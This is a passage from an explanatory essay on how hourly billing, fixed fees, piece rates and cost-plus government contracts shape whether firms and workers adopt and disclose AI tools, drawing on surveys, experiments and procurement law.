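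The ABA's advice on fixed fees is more contentious. It says that if an AI tool makes a task much quicker, charging the same flat fee as without the tool may be unreasonable. Thomson Reuters objects that this applies even when a well-informed client has negotiated the fee in advance. The rule makes sense for a client who doesn't know how long a will or a lease takes to write. A bank with its own legal department needs the protection much less, and may prefer a fixed price because it avoids arguments about hours.

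If firms have to lower a fixed fee in line with the hours, the fee stops rewarding them for saving time. This is the ratchet effect, except that a professional rule, rather than a demanding client, forces the fee down. The ABA wrote only that the old fee "may" be unreasonable, so a firm could still lower its fee by less than the hours fell and share the saving with the client. But the opinion casts doubt on Patrice's advice in Above the Law to charge a flat fee based on what the work used to earn. In Patrice's example, a lawyer finishes a 12-hour job in six hours, keeps the same fee and uses some of the free time to help people who cannot afford a lawyer.

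### Clients ask for a share

Until recently, few clients asked their law firms to use AI or to lower prices because of it. In the 8am survey, 83 percent of respondents said AI had not led clients to push for lower prices, and 75 percent said clients had not asked the firm to show efficiency gains. Thomson Reuters cites two studies in which more than 80 percent of senior corporate lawyers did not require their outside firms to use AI. The largest clients were the first to make such requests. A law firm partner told 9fin, a financial news service, that questions about AI savings appeared in "almost every pitch I see".

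In September 2026, Kaye Wiggins and Joshua Franklin of the Financial Times reported that Wall Street banks were pressing large law firms to cut their fees. Citigroup had started asking firms that bid for its work to explain how much they were saving with AI. Marginal Revolution's *And it begins…(a good start…)* quotes Adam Meshel, Citigroup's global head of legal, who told the newspaper that if AI had reduced the hours on a matter, "our expectation is for costs to come down significantly per transaction". Meshel expected a new arrangement to be in place within about a year.

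Goldman Sachs asked law firms to disclose how much time AI was saving them and expected to share in the benefit, according to HRD's *AI is threatening to disrupt this profession's pay*. Morgan Stanley went further, planning to put most of its outside legal work out to competitive bidding by the end of 2026 and pay for it with fixed fees or other alternatives to hourly billing. Its general counsel, Eric Grossman, said the bank would still pay large sums for the best lawyers' judgment, according to eDiscovery Today's *Wall Street Banks Challenge the Billable Hour Model*. He expected the bank to pay less, but thought firms could stay as profitable as before if they used AI to handle more matters and cut their costs.

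A client who pays by the hour shouldn't have to ask for this, because if a firm works fewer hours at the same rate and bills honestly, the bill falls without any negotiation. The banks' requests suggest that their bills have not fallen much, or that higher rates have offset the reduction in hours. Since 2023, average rates at the largest US firms have risen by 33 percent for associates and 29 percent for partners, according to the legal technology company Persuit. Bloomberg Government could not establish whether any large clients were receiving smaller bills. Norton Rose Fulbright says its clients pay less whenever AI saves time.

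Goldman Sachs's approach relies on law firms to report their savings truthfully, and the firms have reasons not to. If a client and a firm agree to split the saving on the contract review equally, and the firm reports that AI removed six hours at $500, it takes half of the $3,000 off the old bill of $5,000 and collects $3,500. After paying for four hours of work and the tool, it makes $2,600, which is less than the $3,000 it made without AI. The saving is calculated at $500 an hour, but the firm avoids only $200 of cost for each hour it doesn't work. If it cannot bill any of the freed hours to other work, it gains from the tool only if the client takes less than about 37 percent of the $3,000. If the firm reported saving only two hours, it would collect $4,500 and make $3,600.

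Competitive bids for a fixed fee make this confession unnecessary. A firm that can do the review cheaply has a reason to bid low, and it keeps the difference between its bid and its costs. If a rival offers $4,000 for work that used to cost $5,000, the client learns something about the cost of the job without seeing anyone's timesheet. This works only if several firms can do the work and bid independently, and it works better for a standard contract than for a lawsuit that might last one year or five. Gretta Rusanow, who advises law firms at Citi, expects a mixture, with fixed fees for routine work and hourly billing for more complex matters. Bajari and Tadelis's model of building contracts would predict the same division.

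It is still unclear whether the banks will get what they want. In a survey by Citi's law firms group, almost half of large firms said that AI had already affected their pricing, but Rusanow had not yet seen a formal, firm-wide shift away from the billable hour. Writers quoted by eDiscovery Today compare demanding a discount for AI to demanding one because lawyers had replaced typewriters with word processors. The comparison is weaker when a client can take the work elsewhere, because a firm that refuses to lower its price may then lose the whole job. Ford's general counsel, Steven Croley, said the carmaker was hiring more of its own lawyers and doing more work internally where AI made that cheaper.

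### Which response the evidence favors

The evidence counts most clearly against the idea that firms billing by the hour generally refuse to adopt AI. They have bought the tools and their lawyers use them. AI use among lawyers rose from 31 to 69 percent in one year. Some firms may still keep the tools away from work that earns a lot of billable hours, which surveys of individual lawyers would not reveal.

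Falling bills are harder to find. Norton Rose Fulbright expects its lawyers to spend the time AI saves on more valuable work for the same client, or on matters they would otherwise have been too busy to take. An honest firm might plausibly lower the bill on one matter this way and keep its total income. Hours would fall on some tasks and rise on others, and the firm's total hours could keep growing. Padding bills would produce much the same totals. There is no good evidence that padding has been common since AI arrived, but the available data would not show it even if it had been.

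The best-supported account is closest to the fourth response, in which a firm uses the tool and charges a higher rate. But the rate increases are too small to explain on their own how firms have protected their income. In the contract review example, a firm that resold none of its freed hours would have to nearly double its rate to break even, while a firm that resold them all would need a rise of only 2 percent. Rates have been rising by around 7 percent a year, though much of that would probably have happened without AI. Strong demand for lawyers seems to have been the main protection, because it lets firms fill the time that AI frees.

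The boom is therefore a poor test of whether hourly pay discourages efficient tools, because the original argument depends on firms being unable to resell all the hours they save. A slump would be a better test. After the financial crisis of 2008, according to Thomson Reuters, clients examined bills much more closely, and firms used to raising their rates by 5 or 6 percent a year were glad to get 2 percent. In a similar slump, a firm would have idle lawyers, and its clients would be unwilling to pay more per hour, so a tool that cut a job from ten hours to four would cost the firm most of its profit on that job.

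## Why workers hide or refuse tools that save effort

A firm can buy an AI tool, but its employees decide whether to use it and whether to tell anyone. An employee who could use it to write a report in four hours instead of ten may worry that a manager who knew would think less of the report or its author. That employee may hide their use of the tool or not use it at all, even if the firm would profit from its open use.

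Concealment is using AI without telling whoever pays for or evaluates the work. A worker who refuses to use AI has nothing to conceal, and the work takes as long as it did before. A worker can also conceal AI use without padding. For example, a salaried analyst who uses an undisclosed tool to finish early, then starts another project, has not overstated anything.

How workers are paid affects which of these is worth doing. Suppose a freelance analyst values free time at $30 an hour and can write a report in ten hours, or in four with an AI tool that costs almost nothing. The table shows the analyst's pay minus the value of the time spent. It assumes that a client who has agreed to a fixed fee will cut it by 20 percent after learning that the analyst used AI.

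| What the analyst does | $50 an hour | Fixed fee of $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the tool | $200 | $200 |
| Uses it and tells the client | $80 | $280 |
| Uses it, says nothing and reports any hours honestly | $80 | $380 |
| Uses it, says nothing and bills for ten hours | $380 | Does not apply |

Under hourly pay, the analyst gains from hiding the tool only by also padding the hours, because an honest invoice for four hours is just as small whether or not the client knows about the tool. Under the fixed fee, the analyst gains from the tool even after telling the client about it, but gains $100 more by saying nothing. If the client would respond to being told by cutting the fee by more than 36 percent, the analyst would do better to refuse the tool than to use it openly.

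The effect of a penalty therefore depends largely on whether the client can detect AI use. Even a small penalty for disclosure gives the analyst a reason to hide AI use that the client can't detect. If the client always knows, a large enough penalty will stop the analyst from using the tool at all.

### The penalty for disclosure

Experiments suggest that people pay workers less for using AI. *The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 studies in which 4,956 participants consistently set lower pay for workers who used AI than for workers who did not. The result held across different tasks, kinds of employment and forms of pay, and when participants decided on real payments to gig workers rather than hypothetical ones.

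Clients' reasonable expectation that AI-assisted work is likely to be worse doesn't fully explain why they pay less for it. An earlier version of *The AI Penalization Effect* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2025) reported 11 studies in which participants paid AI users less across different perceptions of the work's quality. The researchers held quality constant in some cases and controlled for it statistically in others.

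The earlier version attributed the pay cut to participants' belief that AI users deserved less credit. The 2026 version attributes it to two more specific judgments, about effort and agency. Agency here means how far the worker was the source of the main intellectual or creative contribution. If two designers hand in equally good logos, but one spent a day drawing and the other typed a request into an image generator, many people feel that the first has earned more, because they are paying for what the designer put into the logo as well as the logo itself.

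That isn't necessarily a mistake. Prices tend to fall when work becomes cheaper to do, and a client who pays less for a four-hour report may simply be bargaining, much like the Wall Street banks that want a share of their law firms' savings. In another experiment, reported in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), some participants gave up their own money to reduce the earnings of people who had used a language model for a paid task. Bargaining is a less likely explanation there, because the participants weren't buying the work. The researchers' main explanation is that people think earnings should reflect effort, though envy of easy money could have a similar effect.

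People who use AI also seem to expect disapproval. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments with 4,439 people, in which workers who used AI expected lower ratings of their competence and motivation, and received them. The lower ratings also affected assessments of job candidates. The expectation matters because workers who hide their AI use are responding to what their manager might think, and never learn whether the manager would have minded.

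Reif (2024), on an earlier poster about this research, offers an explanation for the ratings that doesn't depend on prejudice. A good report used to be evidence that its author was able and had worked hard. With AI, a less able or lazier author might have produced the same report, so it is weaker evidence of ability and effort, or in Holmström's terms, a less informative signal of what the agent did. An employer deciding whom to promote, and not just what to pay for one report, has some reason to care about this lost information.

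Kim and colleagues found that the penalty was smaller when employment contracts ruled out pay cuts, and that workers who kept creative control of the core task recovered most of the lost pay. Christoph Riedl, one of the researchers, told reporters that managers who hear only that a worker used AI seem to assume that the AI led the work (The Next Web, *Bosses want you to use AI. Then they credit the AI*). An analyst who explains that they built the argument and then used AI to check the figures should therefore lose less pay than one who adds "written with AI" to the cover page.

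Experiments of this kind are an imperfect guide to working life because most participants judge a stranger once, while a manager who underpays a good analyst may have to replace them. But a manager also has many more ways to penalize someone than a participant who sets one payment. The Next Web describes a worker, Aubrey, who spent more than a year on a project to speed up a medical manufacturing process. Her manager told senior leaders that she had built it in a minute with AI, and later admitted that this had counted against her in her annual review. A single case cannot show how common such treatment is, but studies of one-off payments would not detect a penalty in an annual review.

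### When managers cannot tell

A worker can conceal AI use only if the evaluator can't detect it. *GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies* (Yang, Restrepo Amariles and colleagues, 2025) tested whether managers in legal, audit and advisory roles at a large consulting firm could detect it. The researchers hired two master's students with consulting experience to act as junior analysts. The students wrote four research briefs, short documents that consultants prepare when pitching to a new client, without a language model. They then revised a copy of each with ChatGPT 3.5.

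Ninety-two managers completed the experiment. Each compared both versions of at least one brief, rated their quality and estimated how many hours the analysts had spent on them. The researchers told 43 of the managers which version involved ChatGPT and did not tell the other 49.

The managers who had to guess whether analysts had used ChatGPT did no better than chance. 78 percent thought the analysts had used it when they had, and 73 percent thought so when they had not. Honest disclosure only partly helped, since 44 percent of the managers who were correctly told that a brief involved no ChatGPT still thought it did. An analyst who refuses to use AI may therefore get little credit for the extra work.

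Disclosure changed how managers judged the briefs, as the following table shows.

| Difference between the ChatGPT version and the original | Managers who had to guess | Managers who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, on a seven-point scale | +0.39 | +0.17 |
| Estimated hours of work | about 8% more | about 27% fewer |

Managers who had to guess whether ChatGPT was used rated the ChatGPT versions significantly higher (+0.39) and credited them with about the same amount of work as the others. Among managers who knew, the quality advantage was smaller (+0.17) and not statistically significant, but the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. The evidence that disclosure lowered the estimate of hours is much stronger. These analysts earned €17 an hour, so a 27 percent cut to a ten-hour job would cost them about €45 if pay followed the manager's estimate.

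The managers were also wrong to assume that ChatGPT had saved the students time. The students used it to revise briefs they had already finished, so the ChatGPT versions took more total time than the originals. The assumption was sensible, since most people who use AI to write a first draft probably do save time. But an evaluator who pays for effort may have to infer it from the tool, and can then underpay someone who used the tool to make the work better instead of faster.

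Yang and colleagues call undisclosed use of AI at work "shadow adoption", and their results help explain why a firm might want to end it. Managers' worries about false information and breaches of client confidentiality made them less willing to let analysts use ChatGPT, but these worries had less influence on managers who knew which briefs involved it. Disclosure therefore benefits the firm but harms the analyst.

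Hiding a time-saving tool from a manager can also mislead the firm's clients. A manager who thinks an analyst spent ten hours on a brief may pass that figure to the partners, who use it to set a price. If the work took only four hours, the client might pay for six that nobody worked, even though neither the manager nor the partners meant to pad the bill. Whether the analyst meant to depends on what they wrote on the timesheet.

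The experiment was small and used a language model far weaker than today's. Managers also had no history with the analysts, which may explain some of their distrust. Yang and colleagues suggest that experienced managers are better at recognizing the value of AI-assisted work, but that finding comes from only 58 ratings by a subgroup of managers who had not marked down the analysts' hours. It would need testing in another study before it could guide decisions about whom to put in charge.

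### When the evaluator can see

Software can reveal AI use whether or not the worker wants to disclose it. Some coding assistants add a line naming themselves as co-author of the code they help to write. The Next Web reports that Thomas Prommer, an engineering executive at Adidas, told reporters his engineers stopped using AI when attribution became mandatory, because they did not want their best work "footnoted". One would expect workers to refuse AI like this if they dislike the penalty and can no longer hide their use.

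In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) measured this response in a field experiment with 450 American freelancers hired through Upwork, an online job marketplace. The freelancers were asked to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as dogs, ovens and trucks. For each image, they chose a category and then saw an AI recommendation. If the two differed, they could keep their answer or switch to the AI's. They knew the AI was right 85 percent of the time.

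The job paid $10, and Almog promised to invite 30 percent of the workers back for a similar job at $20. A human resources specialist would score everyone to guide the choice. The specialist would see how many of each worker's final answers were correct and, for two thirds of the workers, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist had instructions to predict who would be most accurate in another session with the same AI.

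| | AI use hidden from the specialist | AI use visible |
|---|---|---|
| Images on which the worker switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Correct final answers | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who were more accurate than the AI alone | 24.7% | 18.5% |

Workers switched to the AI's recommendation about 14 percent less often when the specialist could see their AI use, and their accuracy was 2.7 percentage points lower. They took about two seconds longer over their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and the workers were no better at spotting the AI's mistakes. Almog simulated what would have happened if workers whose AI use was hidden had ignored a random 14 percent of the recommendations they accepted. In the simulation, their gain from the AI fell to almost exactly that of the workers whose use was visible.

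Being observed explains only about a third of the underuse. A worker who accepted every recommendation would have scored about 85 percent. Observed workers fell 8.6 points short of that, and workers the specialist did not observe still fell about six points short.

Almog describes the worker's choice with a simple rule. When the worker and the AI disagree, the worker should switch if

p ≤ κ − λ.

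Here p is the worker's confidence in the original answer, κ is the chance that the AI is right, and λ is the penalty the worker expects for one more switch, measured in correct answers. If nobody can see the switch, λ is zero and the worker should choose whichever answer is more likely to be correct. A positive λ makes the worker keep some answers that are probably wrong.

To see how large the penalty might be, Almog asked 93 of the returning workers to score profiles showing other workers' accuracy and reliance on AI. Although the evaluators earned more if the people they scored highly went on to be accurate, each extra percentage point of reliance lowered the average score by 0.36 points. An extra percentage point of accuracy raised it by about one point. A worker who expected that treatment would have a λ of 0.36. With an AI that is right 85 percent of the time, the worker would switch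 to its answer only when less than 49 percent sure of the original one. Someone who was 60 percent sure would keep the original answer and be wrong more often than if they had switched.

Looking lazy did not seem to be the workers' main fear. At the end of the job, Almog let them choose a sentence for their public feedback that praised their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgment. Among workers whose AI use was hidden, 12 percent chose confidence, compared with 26 percent of those who expected the feedback to reveal whether they had used AI more than average. Effort was the most popular choice in both groups, at 57 and 49 percent respectively. Almog had reminded the second group that heavy reliance on AI might concern future employers, which could have influenced their answers. Even so, the result suggests that evaluators may be paying for more than effort, and that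 workers whose job is to decide when to trust a machine also want to seem capable of disagreeing with it.

Almog tried to reassure half of the observed workers by telling them that the specialist already knew about their good records on Upwork, but these workers avoided the AI just as much as the others. Several explained that this had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI.

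The effect may be larger in ordinary jobs, where evaluators are seldom told so clearly to care only about accuracy. It may also be smaller, since a manager who has worked with someone for years has better evidence of their judgment than a count of switches. Sorting images with a recommendation system also differs from writing with a chatbot, which can do most of the task before the worker has formed an opinion. But the experiment has an advantage over the studies of pay and ratings, because it measured how much accuracy workers gave up in front of someone who was judging them on it.

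### Whether paying for output is enough

If evaluators undervalue work that took little effort, an employer could stop asking about effort and pay per unit of output. A worker who earns a set amount per page has no need to look busy. The case for this kind of pay is strongest where output is easy to count. *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts* (Herbst, 2026) estimates what such pay can achieve.

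Herbst recruited 3,030 workers on Prolific, a platform for short online jobs, to type sentences for five minutes. All received $1 for taking part, and a control group also earned three cents for each correct sentence. The others chose between this piece rate and a flat payment, which Herbst set at random between the equivalent of $1.20 and $21 an hour.

Slow typists have more reason to choose the flat payment, so simply comparing workers on the two kinds of pay would be misleading. Herbst found that slow typists did tend to choose it. Herbst raised some workers' flat payments above what they had agreed to, then compared workers who all received the equivalent of $21 an hour. Those who had accepted offers of $3 or less produced typing worth $4.62 an hour at the piece rate, compared with $6.56 for those who had accepted offers of at least $10.80.

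Because the offers were random, Herbst could separate this self-selection from the effect of the pay. Hourly pay lowered the value of a worker's output by $0.61 an hour, or 8.74 percent of the average, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 15 percent. The surprise increases made no noticeable difference, so a more generous hourly rate did not make up for the weaker incentive.

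This experiment measured how hard people worked, not whether they used AI, so it offers no direct evidence about which form of pay encourages people to adopt new tools. Because everyone typed for five minutes, those on flat pay could work less hard but could not earn more by making the job last longer, which is the main temptation in legal billing. Many workers also disliked the alternative to flat pay. Herbst estimates that 55 percent would accept lower average earnings in return for a guaranteed payment.

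A piece rate should make a time-saving tool attractive, since a typist who works twice as fast earns twice as much. But economists have long argued that workers on piece rates hide faster methods so that their employers won't cut the rate, another form of the ratchet effect. Some useful tools also save the employer something other than the worker's time.

Atkin and colleagues gave football makers in Sialkot a cutting die that saved leather but slowed down cutters on piece rates. When asked why they had not adopted it, owners most often said that the cutters resisted. Some workers also told the owners that the die did not reduce costs.

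The owners had trouble knowing whom to believe, because a cutter who tries a new die quickly learns whether it saves leather, while the owner may have to take the cutter's word for it. Under a fixed piece rate, the cutter loses money from any die that slows the work, and so has a reason to call it useless even if it saves leather. If the cutter instead earns more when costs fall, the cutter gains from recommending the die only if it works. Atkin and colleagues show in a formal model that this conditional pay can lead the cutter to give honest advice.

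The bonus for demonstrating the die to the owner was a rough version of the same idea. Atkin and colleagues estimated that the die would save a typical firm about $454 a month, enough to cover the payments of $150 to a cutter and $120 to a printer in less than three weeks. Even so, only eight of the 13 firms accepted the offer, and five of the 13 adopted the die. One comparison firm also adopted it, but not within the first six months.

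The bonus may not explain the whole effect. The researchers also told owners in the bonus group that their workers had a reason to resist the die, while the comparison firms received only a reminder and the offer of another demonstration. An owner who understood the problem might have pressed the cutters harder even without the bonus. Atkin and colleagues argue that the extra attention alone was not responsible, but with 13 firms in each group, the experiment cannot show how much the bonus and the explanation each contributed.

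It is also puzzling that the owners had not offered such a cheap bonus themselves. They may not have thought of it, or they may have been reluctant to change the area's customary form of pay. One of the largest firms in the cluster, which paid its workers a monthly salary and a performance bonus instead of a pure piece rate, had bought 40 of the dies without receiving a free one. *Organizational Barriers to Adoption of New Technology* (2015), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, concludes that firms that rely on workers' knowledge of new tools need a "credible" way to share the gains with those workers.

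Like the factory owners, employers who want to know where AI saves time depend on the people who use the tools, because they know most about them. But a single bonus may work less well than it did in Sialkot. The cutters' loss was mostly temporary, since with practice they could work almost as fast with the new die as with the old one. Workers who disclose that AI has made a job easier may be paid less for as long as they do that job. If the freelance analyst loses $100 on every report after telling the client about the tool, a $500 bonus would cover the loss for only five reports.

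## Cost-plus contracts and the contractor's profit

The cutters in Sialkot had little reason to save leather because the factory owners paid for it. Similarly, the government pays for the contractor's labor and materials under a cost-plus contract, so a tool that reduces those costs saves the government money. Whether the contractor gains or loses depends on how the contract sets the fee.

Suppose a software company expects a government job to cost $10 million, and AI could cut the cost to $7 million. The table compares four contracts under which the company would make a profit of $0.8 million without AI.

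| How the contract sets profit | Profit without AI | Profit with AI | Change in profit | Government saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee of 8% of actual cost | $0.80m | $0.56m | −$0.24m | $3.24m |
| Fixed fee of $0.8m | $0.80m | $0.80m | none | $3.00m |
| Fixed fee plus 30% of savings | $0.80m | $1.70m | +$0.90m | $2.10m |
| Fixed price of $10.8m | $0.80m | $3.80m | +$3.00m | nothing |

All four follow the same formula:

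profit = F + s × (E − C).

E is the estimated cost, C is the actual cost, and F is the contractor's profit if the two are equal. The contractor's share of each dollar saved is s, which ranges from −0.08 for the percentage fee to 1 for the fixed price. When s is negative, cutting costs reduces the contractor's profit.

Introducing AI may also cost the company something it cannot charge to the contract, such as its managers' time. If that time is worth $0.5 million, the company gains from AI only if it keeps more than about 17 percent of the saving. A fixed fee doesn't fall when the company uses AI, but it doesn't cover this cost either. A busy company might still use AI because it can move the freed staff to other work, like a law firm with clients waiting. An 8 percent fee on $3 million of other work would bring in $0.24 million, the same amount the company loses under the percentage fee.

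### Why Congress banned percentage fees

US law forbids the government from paying a fee set as a percentage of actual cost. In Muschany v. United States (1945), the Supreme Court traced the ban to abuses before and during the First World War. Contractors whose profit rose with their costs had a reason to "pay liberally for reimbursable items". A builder could earn more by accepting a supplier's first price or hiring more workers than the job needed. Percentage contracts in New Zealand during the Second World War also rewarded builders for "spinning out the job", according to NZETC's *War Economy*.

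The Senate's version of the ban in 1940 would have outlawed all cost-plus contracts. The final act outlawed only percentage fees and expressly allowed fixed ones. The Court explained that labor and material prices were rising, and that contractors who had to bear that risk would have charged the government more.

In the Muschany case, an agent found land for the War Department and received 5 percent of the price. The Court allowed the commission because the government knew both the price and the commission before it accepted each offer. A company may likewise set its bid at expected costs plus 8 percent, as long as the total is then fixed. The ban targets contracts that let a company raise its fee by spending more after signing.

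In one decision, GAO, the congressional audit office, identified a banned contract by four features: it sets a percentage rate in advance, applies that rate to actual costs, leaves the total fee unknown at signing, and raises the fee as costs rise. GAO also rejected a sliding scale on which the fee sometimes fell as costs rose, because it still paid more for higher costs overall.

### Profit in every hour

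A time-and-materials contract is legal but can have almost the same effect. Suppose the software company charges $216 an hour, of which $200 covers costs and $16 is profit, and the job takes 50,000 hours without AI. If AI cuts the job to 35,000 hours, the company's profit falls from $0.8 million to $0.56 million, as it would with a fee of 8 percent of costs.

The hourly rate, however, is agreed in advance and is not a percentage of what the company spends. The company can therefore gain by making each hour cheaper, but not by needing fewer hours. If it saves $20 an hour by using less expensive staff who still meet the contract's requirements, it makes an extra $1 million over 50,000 hours.

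The current federal purchasing rules, in *FAR Overhaul*, state that this kind of contract offers "no positive profit incentive" to control costs or use labor efficiently. Officials may use one only when they cannot estimate the extent, length or cost of the work with reasonable confidence. They must also set a ceiling price and check that the contractor is using efficient methods.

An official could use that last duty to ask why a company still writes all its test code by hand. But the official would need to know what current AI tools can do, and the company has little reason to explain. The $10.8 million ceiling doesn't help much either, because it gives the company no reason to finish for $7.56 million.

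The rules list "computer usage charges" among the costs that a contractor can recover as materials. If payments for AI fall under that heading, the contractor gets its money back but makes no profit on them, so it would lose $16 in profit for each hour of work that AI replaces.

### The price of the next contract

A fixed fee is fixed only for the current contract. Officials usually calculate it as a percentage of the estimated cost, according to *Can Profit Policy and Contract Incentives Improve Defense Contract Outcomes?* (Arnold, McNicol and Fasana, 2009), a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research organization that works for the Pentagon. In the paper's example, allowances for risk, management and efficiency add up to 8 percent. If the software company does a $10 million job for $7 million, officials have good reason to estimate the next one at $7 million. At 8 percent,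 the fee would then be $0.56 million. Over a series of contracts, cutting costs therefore reduces a fixed fee as it would a percentage fee, but with a delay.

Officials can partly make up for this. The guidelines Arnold and colleagues describe allow up to 4 percentage points for a contractor's record of reducing costs, compared with 1 point in their example. The full allowance would raise the company's fee to 11 percent, or $0.77 million, which is still less than it made before. But the U.S. Code's *Contracts awarded using procedures other than sealed-bid procedures* limits the fee to 10 percent of estimated cost for most cost-plus work, or $0.7 million here, and to 15 percent for research and development.

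The ratchet effect also weakens the incentives in the other contracts. Under a fixed price, the company gains $3 million from using AI on the first job. If the government then sets the new price at $7 million plus 8 percent, the company earns $0.24 million less on each later job than it would have without AI, so 13 later contracts would wipe out the gain. If the company instead receives 30 percent of the savings, four would be enough.

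Weapons programs are more vulnerable because a company typically develops a system under one contract and then makes far more money producing it under later, larger ones. If it discovers a cheaper method during development, it may profit more by holding the method back until it has agreed the production price. Arnold and colleagues expect the prospect of production profits to weaken incentives to cut costs earlier in a program. They also point out that those profits are useful, because companies compete to design the best system to win the production work.

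The government may soon know more about its contractors' costs. *Pentagon Memo Seeks Access to Contractor Financial Systems* (Jamison, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Stephen Feinberg, the Pentagon's second-ranking official, ordered the development of software to automate access to contractors' financial systems. Better data would help officials spot inflated estimates. It could also make the ratchet effect worse, since a contractor would find it harder to keep any saving for longer than one contract.

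The Pentagon has sometimes rewarded investment directly instead. In the mid-1970s it paid contractors a markup on the cost of equipment to persuade them to rely more on machinery and less on labor. Arnold and colleagues judge that this worked, but warn that a contractor that already has enough equipment will only raise its costs by buying more. A markup on AI spending would have the same weakness, because it would pay contractors to buy AI whether or not the job needed it.

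### The case for cost-plus

In Bajari and Tadelis's model of building contracts, described earlier, cost-plus is better when the expected cost of haggling over changes exceeds the saving from a fixed price. AI makes that saving larger. Suppose haggling over a major change would waste $5 million. If a fixed price would save $0.5 million, cost-plus is better when the chance of such a change exceeds 10 percent. If a fixed price would lead the contractor to adopt AI and save $3 million, the chance has to exceed 60 percent. However, AI may also make changes more likely, because an agency that learns what the software can do may ask for something different halfway through the job.

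The case for cost-plus contracts is clearest for major weapons. Wang and San Miguel (2011), in *Unintended Consequences of Advocating Use of Fixed-Price Contracts in Defense Acquisition Practice*, argue that the designs are highly uncertain and that the Pentagon often changes its requirements during the work. The Pentagon is also the only buyer, so a contractor cannot easily use its investment to serve other customers. Contractors might refuse the work if the government didn't share these risks.

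Often there is also only one plausible seller. Wang and San Miguel report that single-source contracts made up 87 percent of spending on major programs in 2008, up from 76 percent in 2004. Without competing bids to show how much AI has cut the cost, the Pentagon has to negotiate with a company that knows far more than it does about the company's costs. A company that expects AI to reduce the cost of a job to $7 million has no reason to disclose that before agreeing to a price of $10.8 million.

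Sharing the savings doesn't solve that problem, because it rewards contractors for high estimates as well as for efficiency. If the software company persuades the government that the $10 million job will cost $12 million, it earns $0.6 million from a 30 percent share of the "savings" without becoming any more efficient. During the First World War, the government agreed to pay a shipbuilder half of any savings below the estimated cost. In a later dispute over the bonus, the U.S. Supreme Court found that the contracts did not require the builder to make any special effort to become more efficient.

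In *A Theory of Incentives in Procurement and Regulation* (1993), the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole studied how a government should buy from a company that knows its own costs better than the government does. They concluded that the government should offer a menu of contracts and let the company choose. The most efficient companies pick a fixed price, while companies with higher costs pick contracts that repay more of what they spend.

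Suppose the software company knows whether AI will help with the job, but the government does not. The government offers a choice between a fixed price of $8.5 million and cost-plus with a fee of $0.8 million. If AI would cut the cost to $7 million, the company makes $1.5 million under the fixed price, or $1 million after the $0.5 million it cannot charge to the contract. That is more than the $0.8 million fee, so it takes the fixed price. If AI is no help, the company would lose $1.5 million under the fixed price, so it takes cost-plus. The government pays $8.5 million if AI helps and $10.8 million if it does not. If the government offered only a fixed price, it would have to pay about $10.8 million in both cases to be sure that the company accepted.

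This works only if the company keeps some of the saving. If the fixed price were $8 million, the company would make only $0.5 million after introducing AI, so it would choose cost-plus instead. The government must also avoid using what it learns to cut the next price, or the company may hide its low costs the first time. Besser (2025), in *Maintaining a Healthy U.S. Defense Industrial Base*, proposes something similar for major weapons, using cost-plus contracts with incentive fees that make honest estimates profitable for contractors.

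### Evidence from defense programs

The evidence does not show that contracts that reward saving control costs much better than contracts that don't, so the form of the fee may not be decisive. In June 2013, a Pentagon report on major programs found that no type of contract controlled costs better than the others, particularly in development and early production, according to Darryl Walker, a consultant and former Pentagon auditor. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said the finding showed that fixed prices were "not a magic bullet".

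Arnold and colleagues found that contracts with incentive or award fees generally had less cost growth, but they doubted that using more such contracts would improve results. A contractor that takes on more risk will probably ask for a higher target cost in return. A job that costs $11 million is 10 percent over a $10 million target but 8 percent under a $12 million target, and the government is no better off in the second case.

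Comparisons like these also have a selection problem. Riskier projects tend to get cost-plus contracts, and those projects would tend to go over budget under any contract. The purchasing rules require some of this sorting, since officials may repay costs only when they cannot define the work well enough, or estimate its cost accurately enough, to set a fixed price.

Suppose that routine projects run 5 percent over budget and novel ones 40 percent, whatever the contract. There are equal numbers of each, and agencies use cost-plus contracts for 80 percent of the novel projects and 20 percent of the routine ones, and fixed-price contracts for the rest. Cost-plus projects would then average 33 percent over budget and fixed-price projects 12 percent, even though the contract made no difference.

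This makes the 2013 finding of no clear difference more surprising, because selection alone should have made fixed-price contracts look better. The finding suggests that fixed prices did little to control costs on those programs, although nearly all major weapons programs may be so risky that there was little selection among them.

In *Avoiding Terminations, Single-Offer Competition, and Costly Changes with Fixed-Price Contracts*, Sanders, Hunter and colleagues complain that officials have little research to guide their choice of contract type. Their study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, examines how many offers a contract attracts, how often the government changes it, how much the changes cost and whether the government terminates it. The measures of changes are a reasonable test of Bajari and Tadelis's concern about renegotiation.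 But the four measures would not reveal much about efficiency, because a contractor that halved its labor costs with AI might look the same as any other on all of them.

A fixed price gives a contractor the strongest incentive to control its costs, but the contractor can still lose money. Boeing agreed to fixed prices for the KC-46, a refueling aircraft, and for the replacement for Air Force One. According to Besser, Boeing has lost billions of dollars on such programs, and its chief financial officer has said the company does not intend to sign new fixed-price development contracts. Leaders at L3Harris, another large contractor, have also said the industry is increasingly unwilling to bid for them.

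Under cost-plus, taxpayers would have paid for the overruns, and Boeing might have let them grow larger, so its losses don't prove that cost-plus would have been cheaper. But a government with few possible suppliers has to worry about any contract that drives one of them away.

The Pentagon, IDA and CSIS studies don't compare AI use across contract types, and the first two are much older than today's tools, so they cannot show whether a fixed price leads contractors to adopt AI. The football study in Sialkot is more relevant because it measured adoption directly and randomly varied workers' incentives, but a defense contractor is a very different kind of business. A useful study would follow similar jobs under different types of contract and record which tools the contractors used and how many hours they worked.

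### Fixed prices by default

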